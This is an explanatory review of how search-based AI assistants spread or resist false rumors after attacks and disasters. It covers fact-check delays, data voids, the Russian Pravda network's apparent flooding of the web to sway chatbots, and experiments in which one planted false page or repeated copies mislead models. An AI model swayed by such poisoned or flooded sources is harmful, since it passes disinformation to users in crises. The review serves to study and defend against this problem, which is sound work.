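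Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories about the 2022 US midterm elections, which researchers had collected from Twitter as the stories appeared. They found fact-checks for 63. The first fact-check appeared a median of four days after the story and three days after its peak activity, and for 32% of the 63 it took more than a week.

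When the first fact-check of a typical story appeared, 79% of the posts about it were already online. Interest was usually falling by then, so the fact-check can't have caused most of the decline. Fact-checks also reached few of the people posting, since only 1.2% of the posts about the 63 stories linked to one.

The most relevant recent measurement for crises is in *Too Little, Too Late* (Shahi and Mejova, 2025), which studied tweets about the war in Ukraine that fact-checkers had identified as misinformation. Over half of the tweets were from the first three months after the 2022 invasion. The median tweet had received 90% of its retweets within 28 hours, but the median time from tweet to fact-check was six days. A few very late fact-checks raised the mean to 30 days.

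Users of X (formerly Twitter) can be faster through Community Notes, a program in which they write and rate corrections. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note, and *Better with Experience* (2026) reports six to seven hours. In both analyses, raters took about seven more hours to reach a verdict. The analyses use different samples, so the lower figure doesn't show that the program has sped up.

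These numbers range from hours to days partly because each measurement starts and stops at different events.

| Source | Start | End | Typical delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zubiaga and colleagues | First tweet of a rumor that proved false | Tweet that settled it | Over 14 hours |
| Shao and colleagues | Sharing of links to fake-news sites | Sharing of links to fact-checking sites | About 13 hours |
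| Wack and colleagues | First post of an election story | First fact-check found through Google | 4 days |
| Shahi and Mejova | A false tweet about the war in Ukraine | Fact-check article on that tweet | 6 days |
| *Better with Experience* | A misleading health post | First Community Note | 6–7 hours |

The figures in the top two rows measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. Zubiaga and colleagues timed individual rumors and stopped at the first tweet with the right information. Hoaxy's 13 hours is the lag between total sharing of false stories and total sharing of fact-checks. A big news day can raise both totals even if none of the fact-checks address that day's false stories, and a claim that took four days to correct would hardly affect the result. Shao and colleagues also smoothed out daily but not weekly patterns in the Hoaxy data, and they do not rule out longer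 delays.

Wack and colleagues come closest to measuring the correction lag an assistant would encounter, because they looked for pages that a search engine could find. But they counted a page only if it called itself a fact-check and came from a source rated as unbiased and highly credible. An ordinary news story or a county official's statement didn't count even if it refuted the claim, so a search could have found some corrections in less than four days.

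Every figure in the table also excludes claims that were never corrected. In the election data, 72 of 135 stories had no correction, so the median election story had no fact-check. Shahi and Mejova could not have found such cases because they chose their tweets from fact-checkers' articles. For an attack or disaster, the evidence suggests that information settling a false rumor often takes half a day or more to appear, and that a fact-check article, if anyone writes one, takes several days.

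### Reshares are not web pages

If 1,000 people retweet the same post, a search engine still has only one post to index, but it may have 1,000 if they each write the claim in their own words. The number of separate cascades, each consisting of an original post and its retweets, therefore matters more directly to a search than the size of any one cascade. True rumors may be more prominent by this measure than their small cascades suggest. Vosoughi and colleagues found that true rumors were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades, perhaps because many people post a widely reported fact independently.

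Cascade size can still affect search results indirectly, because a popular rumor gives bloggers, reporters and ad-funded sites a reason to publish pages about it. None of these studies compared the number of reshares with the number of pages, so the strength of this effect is unknown. The death of the actor Alan Rickman in January 2016 is one small example. A rumor spread that it was a hoax, and a search of Hoaxy's records for his name found 15 addresses on fake-news sites and two on fact-checking sites. Some of the 15 were copies of the same article, and at least one seems from its address to have reported the death correctly, but pages from fake-news sites still outnumbered the fact-checks.

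Fact-checkers respond less predictably to popularity. The election stories they covered had a median of 9,613 posts, compared with 1,687 for those they didn't cover. But once Wack and colleagues accounted for the kind of claim and its timing, a story's number of posts in its first day did not predict whether it got a fact-check. The kind of claim mattered a lot. All nine stories that presented odd-looking results as proof of fraud got a fact-check, compared with only 6 of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. Wack and colleagues think fact-checkers favored claims they could easily disprove over first-person accounts.

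Many rumors after an attack are first-person accounts, such as a witness's report of a second gunman. If the same preference holds there, many pages could repeat such a rumor while none correct it, leaving a data void in which a search would return only the rumor. The original posts also tend to stay online. When Shahi and Mejova checked in May 2024, more than a year after the last tweet about Ukraine in their dataset, 84% of those tweets were still up.

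## What does a web search find in the first hours after an event?

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, coined the term "data void". In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, danah boyd recalled that she and Golebiewski had noticed people filling the web with pages about phrases that nobody else used. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the term to searches for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. In 2018, Bing and Google both showed a count of tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly weather reports, directory listings and similar pages that companies generate for every town in the country. Anyone who built a website about the town could have got it onto that page fairly easily, and fewer than 3% of Bing searches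 led anyone to the next page.

Breaking news quickly turns obscure names into popular searches. Hardly anyone searched for the Texas town of Sutherland Springs until a gunman opened fire in its Baptist church in November 2017. Few good pages about the town or the gunman existed, and people on Twitter and Reddit took advantage of this to link both names to "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascist activists. Within hours they had influenced the first page of results and the autocomplete suggestions.

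Reporters looked into the claim, which made it more prominent. Newsweek's headline was "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search engines cut it off after "Murders", so people who only skimmed the results saw a well-known magazine apparently confirming the rumor. Vice and the fact-checking site Snopes later published corrections. An assistant that works from short previews instead of whole pages might also miss the end of such a headline.

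In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, Kylan Rutherford, who studies AI and politics at New York University, advises people to treat breaking news skeptically and give reliable sources "an hour or two" to catch up. News organizations can usually confirm within that time that an attack happened, but false rumors about it typically take half a day or more to settle. A search may therefore find reliable reports of the attack long before it finds reliable information about a particular rumor.

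### How a rumor's wording leads to the pages that spread it

Search engines choose pages by how well they match the words of a query and by other signals, such as links and what earlier users clicked on. Suppose that after an explosion at a power station, a rumor spreads that a gray van drove away minutes earlier. Someone who searches for "power station explosion cause" will find news reports in which officials say they don't know the cause yet. Someone who searches for "gray van power station" at the same moment will find pages that mention a gray van. If there was no van, reporters and police have had little reason to mention one, so nearly all of these pages come from people spreading the rumor.

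A search for a little-known name can also lead straight to a false story. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on January 17, 2025, Russian state media claimed that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. The name had previously belonged only to an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant, so searches for it led to the claim. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reproduces answers in which Meta's and You.com's assistants repeated it as fact. Sadeghi works at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Denmark's Defense Command denied the story in an email to NewsGuard, but a search can't find an emailed denial until someone publishes it. A fabricated news article filled a similar gap in search results after the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025.

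Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015, wrote that his radicalization began when he typed a phrase about Black people's crimes against white people into Google. Golebiewski and boyd explain that only white supremacist communities were making websites with that phrase, and that the first site Roof found belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens. News coverage of the murders later gave search engines better pages to return. White nationalists then switched to a new phrase.

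The wording of an assistant's query affects whether it finds the rumor. An assistant might turn a question about the gray van into a neutral search for the cause of the explosion, or it might keep the user's words and retrieve the rumor. A query that keeps the user's words can also find a fact-check once somebody has written one, because a fact-check has to repeat a rumor to refute it.

### People who searched to check a false story

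In five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that searching online made people about 20% more likely to believe false stories (*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*). The experiments tested the advice, often given by technology companies and government agencies, to look up a story you doubt.

In one experiment, participants rated news stories no more than two days old. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online and told the others not to. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that the experiment had 3,006 participants and that searching increased belief in false stories by 19%. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people would have believed a false story without searching (an invented figure), about 36 would have believed it after searching.

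*New Research Suggests Online Search Can Increase Belief in Misinformation* (Iyer, 2023) describes another experiment, in which people rated a story, searched online, and then rated it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false story as false or misleading changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed their answer to false or misleading.

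The effect persisted when people checked stories three to six months after publication, which suggests that late corrections are not the whole problem. One possible reason is that many false stories are never fact-checked, including over half of the election stories that Wack and colleagues examined. Another, suggested by Aslett and colleagues, is that low-quality publishers reuse distinctive phrases across stories, so readers who search for those phrases find more pages repeating the claim.

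In the fifth experiment in CSMaP's *Evaluating the Truthfulness of Fake News Through Online Searches*, participants installed a browser plug-in that recorded their search results. Belief in false stories rose mainly among people whose results included lower-quality sites. However, results depend partly on what people type, and participants with low digital literacy tended to get worse ones, so some of the difference in belief may come from the people rather than the pages. The experiment that randomly assigned people to search doesn't have this weakness, but it can't show why searching misled them.

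Aslett and colleagues found that searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sites, but its effect on belief in true stories from mainstream sites was inconsistent. Searching seems to make an obscure story more believable whether or not it is true, perhaps because people take finding it in several places as confirmation.

Rutherford and his colleagues, at the same research center, repeated the comparison with Google and Perplexity. In a data void, both tools increased belief in false stories, but Perplexity did so much less often. Many Perplexity users also checked Google, which makes the comparison less clear. Rutherford gave no figures in the interview. Still, the result suggests that an assistant can partly compensate for poor search results.

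### An example with invented figures

In an example with invented figures, an attack happens at hour 0, and pages repeating a false rumor about it appear at 20 an hour. Pages correcting the rumor appear at 40 an hour, but only from hour 13, which is a plausible lag. A search draws 10 of these pages at random.

At hour 14 the pool holds 280 rumor pages and 40 corrective ones, so each draw has an 87.5% chance (280/320) of being a rumor page. The chance that all ten draws are rumor pages is 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. An hour after the first corrections appear, about a quarter of searches would still return only rumor pages.

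If the ranker makes each corrective page five times as likely to appear as each rumor page, the 40 corrective pages count as 200. Their share rises to 200/480, or 42%, and the chance of drawing none of them falls to about 0.5%.

The general formula uses r for the number of new rumor pages per hour, c for new corrective pages per hour, L for the correction lag, w for the ranker's weight on corrective pages, k for the number of pages drawn and t for the hour of the search. The corrective share s is zero until hour L. After that:

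s = wc(t − L) / [wc(t − L) + rt]

Chance of drawing no corrective page = (1 − s)ᵏ

The formula treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the pool is much larger than ten pages.

| Hour | Rumor pages | Corrective pages | Corrective share, equal weights | Searches with no correction | Corrective share, five to one | Searches with no correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
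| 12 | 240 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 14 | 280 | 40 | 12.5% | 26% | 42% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 360 | 200 | 36% | 1.2% | 74% | under 0.001% |
| 26 | 520 | 520 | 50% | 0.1% | 83% | under 0.001% |

Before hour 13, no value of w helps because there are no corrections to weight. Deleting rumor pages doesn't help much either. If a search company removed half of them at hour 12, the pool would still contain 120 rumor pages and no corrections. Golebiewski and boyd similarly object to removal because new bad pages can easily replace the old ones when nobody has written good ones. The most an assistant can do with such a pool is tell the user that it found no confirmation.

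A longer lag makes good ranking much less effective. If corrections began after four days, the median for the election stories, and the other rates stayed the same, the pool would hold 1,940 rumor pages and 40 corrective pages an hour after corrections began. About 82% of searches would return no correction, or 37% with the five-to-one weighting. These percentages are too high for most rumors, because people lose interest and stop writing new pages about them.

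Searching with the rumor's wording can make corrective pages less likely to appear than rumor pages. If a query about the gray van makes them only a fifth as likely to appear, their share of results at hour 14 falls to about 3%, and 75% of searches find no corrective pages.

Corrections that an assistant can't read are also missing from its pool. In a March 2026 memo, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described Claude as using Brave for search, Gemini as using Google's own index, and ChatGPT as having used a mix of Bing and Google, so two assistants may draw on different pools. Many Western news organizations charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers, whereas state media tend to be free and open. If an assistant couldn't read half of the corrective pages in the example, 50% of equally weighted searches at hour 14 would return no corrections, up from 26%.

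Real search engines tend to return similar top results for the same query rather than a random draw of pages, and a single police statement could rank first as soon as it appears. The percentages are therefore best read as averages over many rumors and queries, because for any one query the correction may appear almost every time or almost never.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites, run from Moscow, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025, the nonprofit warned that the network seemed to target large language models (LLMs) more than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". In March, NewsGuard tested ten assistants on 15 false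 claims from the network, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. The assistants repeated the network's arguments a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*.

There is some evidence that Russian propagandists want to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This doesn't show that the tactic works.

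Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Manchester and Bern, producing 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot. Four of these used the site to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 cast doubt on the claim, but about a third of those doubting answers presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

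Fourteen of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's prompts, and the other 20 from prompts that the researchers had matched to details found only in Pravda stories. Prompts about false claims that major news organizations had widely debunked produced no citations of the network. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would lead assistants to cite the network on all kinds of questions, while a data void would lead them to cite it only when there are few better pages. They conclude that data voids explain the results better.

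This inference is weaker than it looks, because deliberate flooding would probably produce the same pattern. A network that floods the web would still compete with hundreds of good pages on a well-covered question, but with none on an obscure one. The citations therefore can't show whether someone created the gap on purpose, which Alyukov and colleagues accept sometimes happens. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, also blames voids in a commentary titled *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The two sides largely agree on how the false claims get into answers, and disagree more about how often it happens and what to do about it.

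NewsGuard's figure of one third is probably too high for ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues criticize the company for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, for choosing obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also sells AI companies data on false claims through a service called FAILSafe, so it benefits when those companies worry about the problem. But Alyukov and colleagues' own figure of 5% is not an estimate for ordinary use either, since ten of their 13 prompts were narrow and they ran them all on one day.

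Larger studies suggest that assistants rarely repeat propaganda or cite disinformation sites when answering everyday questions. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated questions from documented propaganda and news items. They found that propaganda was repeated much less often than the small studies had suggested, especially in response to questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) covers four assistants that cited about 28,700 sources across several topics. In answers about the war in Ukraine, about 130 of the sources were disinformation sites, and roughly three quarters of those had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

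However, the war in Ukraine had been going on for years by then, and thousands of reporters had covered it. A new attack is more like the narrow prompts, because few reliable pages exist on any of its details in the first hours. Low rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine are therefore a poor guide to the first day after an attack.

Blocking the network's websites is the obvious response to flooding, but it doesn't add reliable coverage where there is little. Sadeghi reports that in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some assistants had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, which they now took from other unreliable sites. In July 2026, Euronews (2026) reported on a test involving r-FBI, another Russian outlet, which the European Union has sanctioned. All five models in the test cited it. Of their answers, 16.6% used its material in a way that could serve propaganda,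 while 52% rejected or debunked the false claims in some way. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini about an allegation that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to the front, a story few reliable outlets would have covered, it cited r-FBI.

### Do assistants make more mistakes when good sources are scarce?

Morgan Wack, who led the study of election fact-checks, has tested the idea more directly in a working paper described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). He found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This fits the worked example, where the corrective share depends on how many pages of each kind exist. NPR gives no figures from the paper, so the size of the effect is unclear. Topics with few reliable sources may also be difficult for other reasons, such as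 involving small places or little-known people, and this could account for some of the errors. But in NPR's own test of foreign propaganda, Claude's failed answers also cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

Reliable pages about an event may be missing in one language but available in another. According to Sadeghi, tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group found that assistants were especially prone to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer reliable pages. Assistants can get around the problem by searching in several languages. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. The AI tool he was using found the debunking and summarized it for him.

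A single correction may make a large difference. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes an audit of four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations, with 2,268 answers. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that at least one certified fact-checking organization had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. They also tended to echo the vocabulary of corrections published before their training data ended, which suggests that the fact-checks worked through training rather than search. Some of the gap may instead come from which claims get checked. If fact-checkers favor easily disproved claims, models might reject those more often even without a fact-check.

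## Why do models repeat false claims when the right answer is also in front of them?

A correction improves an assistant's answer only if a search returns it and the model then relies on it. Searches soon after a rumor starts may return only pages that repeat it, while later searches are more likely to return corrections as well. If every page repeats the same falsehood, the model can avoid it only by recognizing that the pages are weak and declining to answer. If the pages conflict, the model can compare them. In experiments, models compare pages fairly well but rarely decline to answer.

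### When nothing contradicts the false claim

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured how well models ignore untrustworthy documents. They made up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could know the answers from training, and had GPT-4o write documents about them. Some documents imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica or the New York Times. Others imitated the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction, or rambling conspiracy writing from an unknown source.

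In one test, Ahdritz and Kleiman gave a model 15 irrelevant documents and one untrustworthy document that contained an answer. They told it to disregard sources that weren't clearly trustworthy and to say "I don't know" if it was unsure. Another test included a reliable document that gave a slightly different answer to the same question. A third asked for a factual summary drawn from one reliable and one unreliable document. The table gives the error rates when the unreliable document was conspiracy writing and the reliable one imitated the New York Times.

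| Model | Question, conspiracy document only | Question, both documents | Summary, both documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 17% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 6% | 31% |
| o3 | 100% | 5% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 7% | 7% |

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It accepted the conspiracy document's figure every time that document was its only source, but was wrong only 5% of the time when it also had the better article. So it could tell the sources apart, but it didn't decline to answer when its only source was bad.

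Most models made more errors when summarizing than when answering questions, probably because the documents in the summary test did not contradict each other. Each document contained a fact that the other lacked, and a summary counted as an error if it included the dubious one. News about a new rumor would often have the same pattern. After the power station explosion, for example, an assistant could combine a news report that doesn't mention a gray van with a blog post that does, and the two would not conflict. This is an inference from invented documents, but it fits the high error rates in the last column.

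*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found the same contrast in a system where several AI agents write notes to a shared store and another model answers questions from it. When the store had nothing on a subject, the model declined to answer in all 1,551 trials. When it had one false note and no true one, models stated the false claim as fact in 97% to 99% of trials. When it had one true note beside the false one, 15% of answers gave only the false value and another 29% gave both values. A model that reliably declines to answer when it finds nothing may therefore answer when all it finds is a single rumor.

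Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models could usually identify the better source when asked, but had more trouble acting on that judgment. In its working notes on one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a fan-fiction page as creative writing to use with caution, but its summary still named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the cause is training, where models see text from every kind of source without labels and seldom see two documents on one subject together, but they didn't test this.

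Models also seem to use style to tell sources apart. When the researchers replaced the invented documents with pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, GPT-4o's average error rate rose from 20% to 29%. The articles in each pair had similar styles, and a fabricated news story about an attack would also read much like a real one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose from 9% to 24%, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, and the researchers counted those answers as errors. For a rumor that nobody has checked, "I don't know" would often be the right answer.

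### When one false page is enough

The low error rates for conflicting documents may be too optimistic because Ahdritz and Kleiman gave the model both documents, while a real assistant has to decide when to stop searching. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results in an artificial version of the web, and the accuracy of six leading models fell sharply. The models had unrestricted access to true pages, but they did little extra searching and remained overconfident. If the first plausible page about a fresh rumor is false, a model that stops there would be no better off than one with no correct page available.

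Longer research does not remove the problem. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that run many searches and write a long report. Adding a single misleading document raised how often, on average, the agents adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. The researchers kept only documents that several models consistently classified as misleading. As in the SMeL Test, then, models could recognize a bad document when checking it and still use it when writing. But the researchers also chose documents that seemed credible, and an average rumor may be less persuasive.

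### Query, search or reasoning?

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the false material. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, instead used real questions whose answers change over time. Their test set, TREK, has 144 of these questions from three existing collections. The two best of the 13 models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 70.1% and 64.6% correctly with web search.

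To find out why those two models failed, the researchers first set aside cases in which the reference answer was out of date or the grader had made a mistake. They then ran two checks on each remaining failure. One was whether the search results included the pages with the answer, or any others with the same information. If they didn't, a language model reviewed the queries. Queries aimed at the wrong person, date or fact counted as a query failure, and sensible queries that still missed the evidence counted as a retrieval failure.

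The other check tested how the model used the evidence. The researchers had the model answer again from the correct pages alone, and if it was still wrong, they recorded a failure of interpretation. If it was right, they had it answer once more from the correct pages mixed with everything the original search had returned. They counted a wrong answer here as distraction, because the only change was the addition of distractors, which are retrieved documents that point to a wrong answer. One failure could receive a label from each check.

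Distraction was the main problem. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved interpretation or distraction, and 27.8% involved the query or the retrieval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Two people reviewed 94 failures by hand and agreed closely with the automatic labels.

These percentages come from few cases. The percentages and the reported significance tests are consistent with 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The questions also lean toward hard reasoning, since 64 of the 144 came from a collection whose creators refined each question until leading models failed on it.

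Search also matters. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but only 41.0% with Tavily, a commercial alternative, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both below the 48.6% it scored without search. Reasoning is therefore the weak point when a strong model has a good search tool and someone has already answered the question online. In the first hours after an attack, a data void can make retrieval the main problem again.

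### What happens as the distractors get worse

Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a fixed version of the test. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, answered the 144 questions from supplied documents, which always included the correct ones. The researchers kept the number of distractors roughly constant, at up to 20, and varied their type.

One question is who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often. An outdated page lists two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, as tied with four wins. An off-target page names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins only among performing artists. A republished page gives the old tie under a new date. A fabricated page, made by changing a few words in a correct one, credits John Hanes with six wins. The republished and fabricated pages had addresses such as totally-real-news.info. In the hardest version of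 the test, the researchers hid all the addresses, including the genuine ones.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It also covers three methods meant to reduce distraction, which the researchers compared with answering directly.

| Documents supplied | Direct answer | Reranking | Filtering | Structured evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct pages only | 70.8 | – | – | – |
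| Plus outdated pages | 64.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Plus outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 54.9 | 52.8 | 56.9 |
| Plus republished and fabricated pages as well | 43.1 | 40.3 | 57.6 | 35.4 |
| The same, with addresses hidden | 34.0 | 33.3 | 43.1 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages lowered the model's accuracy by about six points, and false pages lowered it by almost 28. Two other models, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, showed a similar decline. In a smaller trial with outdated pages, accuracy did not differ significantly whether there were 5 distractors or 20, or whether the correct page came first or last. The content of the distractors seems to have mattered more than their number.

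Reranking scores each document by relevance and date and keeps the ten highest-scoring. Its formula halves the weight of a year-old page, but a week-old page keeps 99.97% of its weight. When a rumor is new and every page about it is recent, the date would make almost no difference to the ranking.

In the structured evidence method, the model lists the answer each document supports and then compares the answers. This did worse than answering directly when the documents included fabricated pages with visible addresses. In the filtering method, the model discards unsuitable documents before it answers. Only filtering clearly helped against false pages, raising accuracy by 14.5 points when addresses were visible and by 9.1 points when they were not. The gains for Qwen3.8-27B were similar.

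Hu and colleagues conclude that models can judge evidence but use that ability far less unless asked. The wording of their instructions may explain some of this. For direct answers, they told the model that the documents conflicted because the fact changes over time, and that it should find the most recent relevant value. They didn't mention that some documents might be false. Those instructions favor a republished page with a new date. The filtering instructions did tell the model to remove untrustworthy information, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the extra filtering step and how much from the warning.

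How well filtering works may also depend on the model. In the paper's main results, GLM-4.7-Flash with filtering had an accuracy of 19.8% against false pages with visible addresses, well below the 34.8% for direct answers. The paper's appendix gives 41.4% for the same test, but the scores for the separate question sets fit 19.8% better.

### Reliance on dates and web addresses

A source cue is a sign of reliability separate from the text itself, such as a web domain or a date. To see how much models rely on these cues, Hu and colleagues swapped them between documents without changing the text. Swapping dates between outdated and correct pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, while swapping web domains between false and correct pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

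Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge evidence by surface signals instead of content. That is a fair description, but it isn't clear that the models were making a mistake. The fabricated pages were near copies of correct ones, so the text offered few clues. A careful person who saw one version under a known newspaper's address and another under totally-real-news.info would also believe the newspaper. With the addresses hidden, even a careful person might not be able to find the right answer. Two annotators checked 30 of the questions and found none that the distractors had made unanswerable, but the researchers accept that some of the others could be.

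On a fresh rumor, this reliance would probably help when a police force denies the story on its own website and the rumor is on an obscure one. It would hurt when a respected outlet repeats the rumor, as news organizations often do before a claim is settled, or when the first accurate account comes from a witness on social media. Dates would help little on the first day, since true and false pages would both be new. An old photograph or story reposted as news of today's attack would resemble TREK's republished pages, and its new date would make it look relevant.

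TREK is still only indirect evidence about breaking news. Its facts typically change over days or weeks, its fabrications are artificial, and a correct answer always exists. After an attack, the accurate answer to many questions is that nobody knows yet, and TREK doesn't test whether models can say so.

### Many copies of one claim

Most rumor pages are not independent reports, because bloggers copy each other and dozens of articles can draw on one eyewitness post. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, treat such copies. They gave each model two tables with conflicting details about an invented person, place or event and made it choose between them. When each side had one table, the models generally favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also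 favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

The researchers then repeated the social media user's table. When two different users each had a table, all the models switched to the social media claim. They all switched again when the same user's table appeared twice, which adds no evidence. But when one table carried the names of both users, the models kept to the government source. The models were evidently responding to repeated text and not to the number of people making the claim.

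Search assistants usually receive each result as a separate document, which resembles the versions of the experiment that misled the models. If ten sites copied one post about the gray van, an assistant might treat them as ten reasons to believe it and disregard a single police statement. This is an inference, since the experiment used short tables and made the models choose between set answers without writing out their reasoning. The models tested are also older and smaller than those behind the main commercial assistants.

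Schuster and colleagues also offered the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible choice because the two claims were equally plausible. Most models seldom chose it. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. Retraining one small model and giving it a similar instruction cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

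Other experiments also show that the balance of true and false documents matters. In the shared-memory study, 15% of answers gave only the false value when there was one false note beside a true one, and 42% did when there were three or more. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, took 200 questions, each with two correct documents, and added one to three false ones. The score of a model that read all the documents together fell by 46%. Repetition may also explain some of the effect of TREK's false pages, because the five fabricated pages for each question could give the same wrong answer.

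Wang and colleagues tried to counter this with a method called MADAM-RAG. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, so that even a single correct document has a copy arguing for it. The copies debate for up to three rounds, and the method then combines their answers. The researchers tested it on RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with up to three valid answers each. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's birth year could refer to the basketball player or a professor. The documents include false and irrelevant ones, and a response scores only if it gives every valid answer and no false one. MADAM-RAG's best score was 34.4%, compared with 32.6% for the same model reading all the documents at once. The gain was larger on a set with one right answer per question, where the same model's score rose from 27.3% to 43.1%.

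Its performance also fell as the number of false documents increased, though it still did better than the alternatives. The task would be harder in the first hours of a rumor, when nine copies of the model might each have a page about the gray van and only one might have the denial. If the search returned no denial, the copies would have no conflicting claims to debate.

### Which kind of disagreement is it?

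Even a model that notices a conflict between pages has to decide how to present it. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each and had experts sort them into five types. In two types, the pages agree or complement each other. In the other three, they conflict because experts hold different opinions, because some information is outdated, or because some is false. The researchers recommend a response for each type. For conflicting opinions, the model should summarize both sides neutrally, and for misinformation it should ignore the false source.

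Models included the correct answer about 90% of the time on questions that had one, but they responded in the recommended way in only 59% to 68% of cases overall. When asked when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, one model gave the right date, April 4, 2017, then added a wrong date from another page as if both could be true. The model that was best at identifying the type of conflict was right 65.3% of the time.

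Having a model identify the type of conflict before answering raised the average rate of suitable responses by nine percentage points. Most of the gain came from conflicts of opinion, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. For outdated and false information combined, its rate rose only from 74.2% to 75.8%, and reached only 80.3% when the model was told the correct type. Just five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, so the study provides little evidence about false claims in particular. Cattan and colleagues think such cases are rare because search engines rank bad pages low, but they took their questions from existing collections, not from breaking news.

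A fresh rumor fits none of the five types well, because nobody has yet established which pages are wrong. A model that treated the gray van rumor as a matter of opinion would follow the advice for that type and give the rumor and the police account equal space, as some assistants did with claims from the Pravda network.

### Questions that assume the rumor

The user's wording can add to the pressure from the documents. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests at five levels of assumption, from neutral questions to demands for a piece of writing that supports the claim with evidence. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims across all levels, either by agreeing or by answering neutrally, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. The same models without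 reasoning did slightly worse overall.

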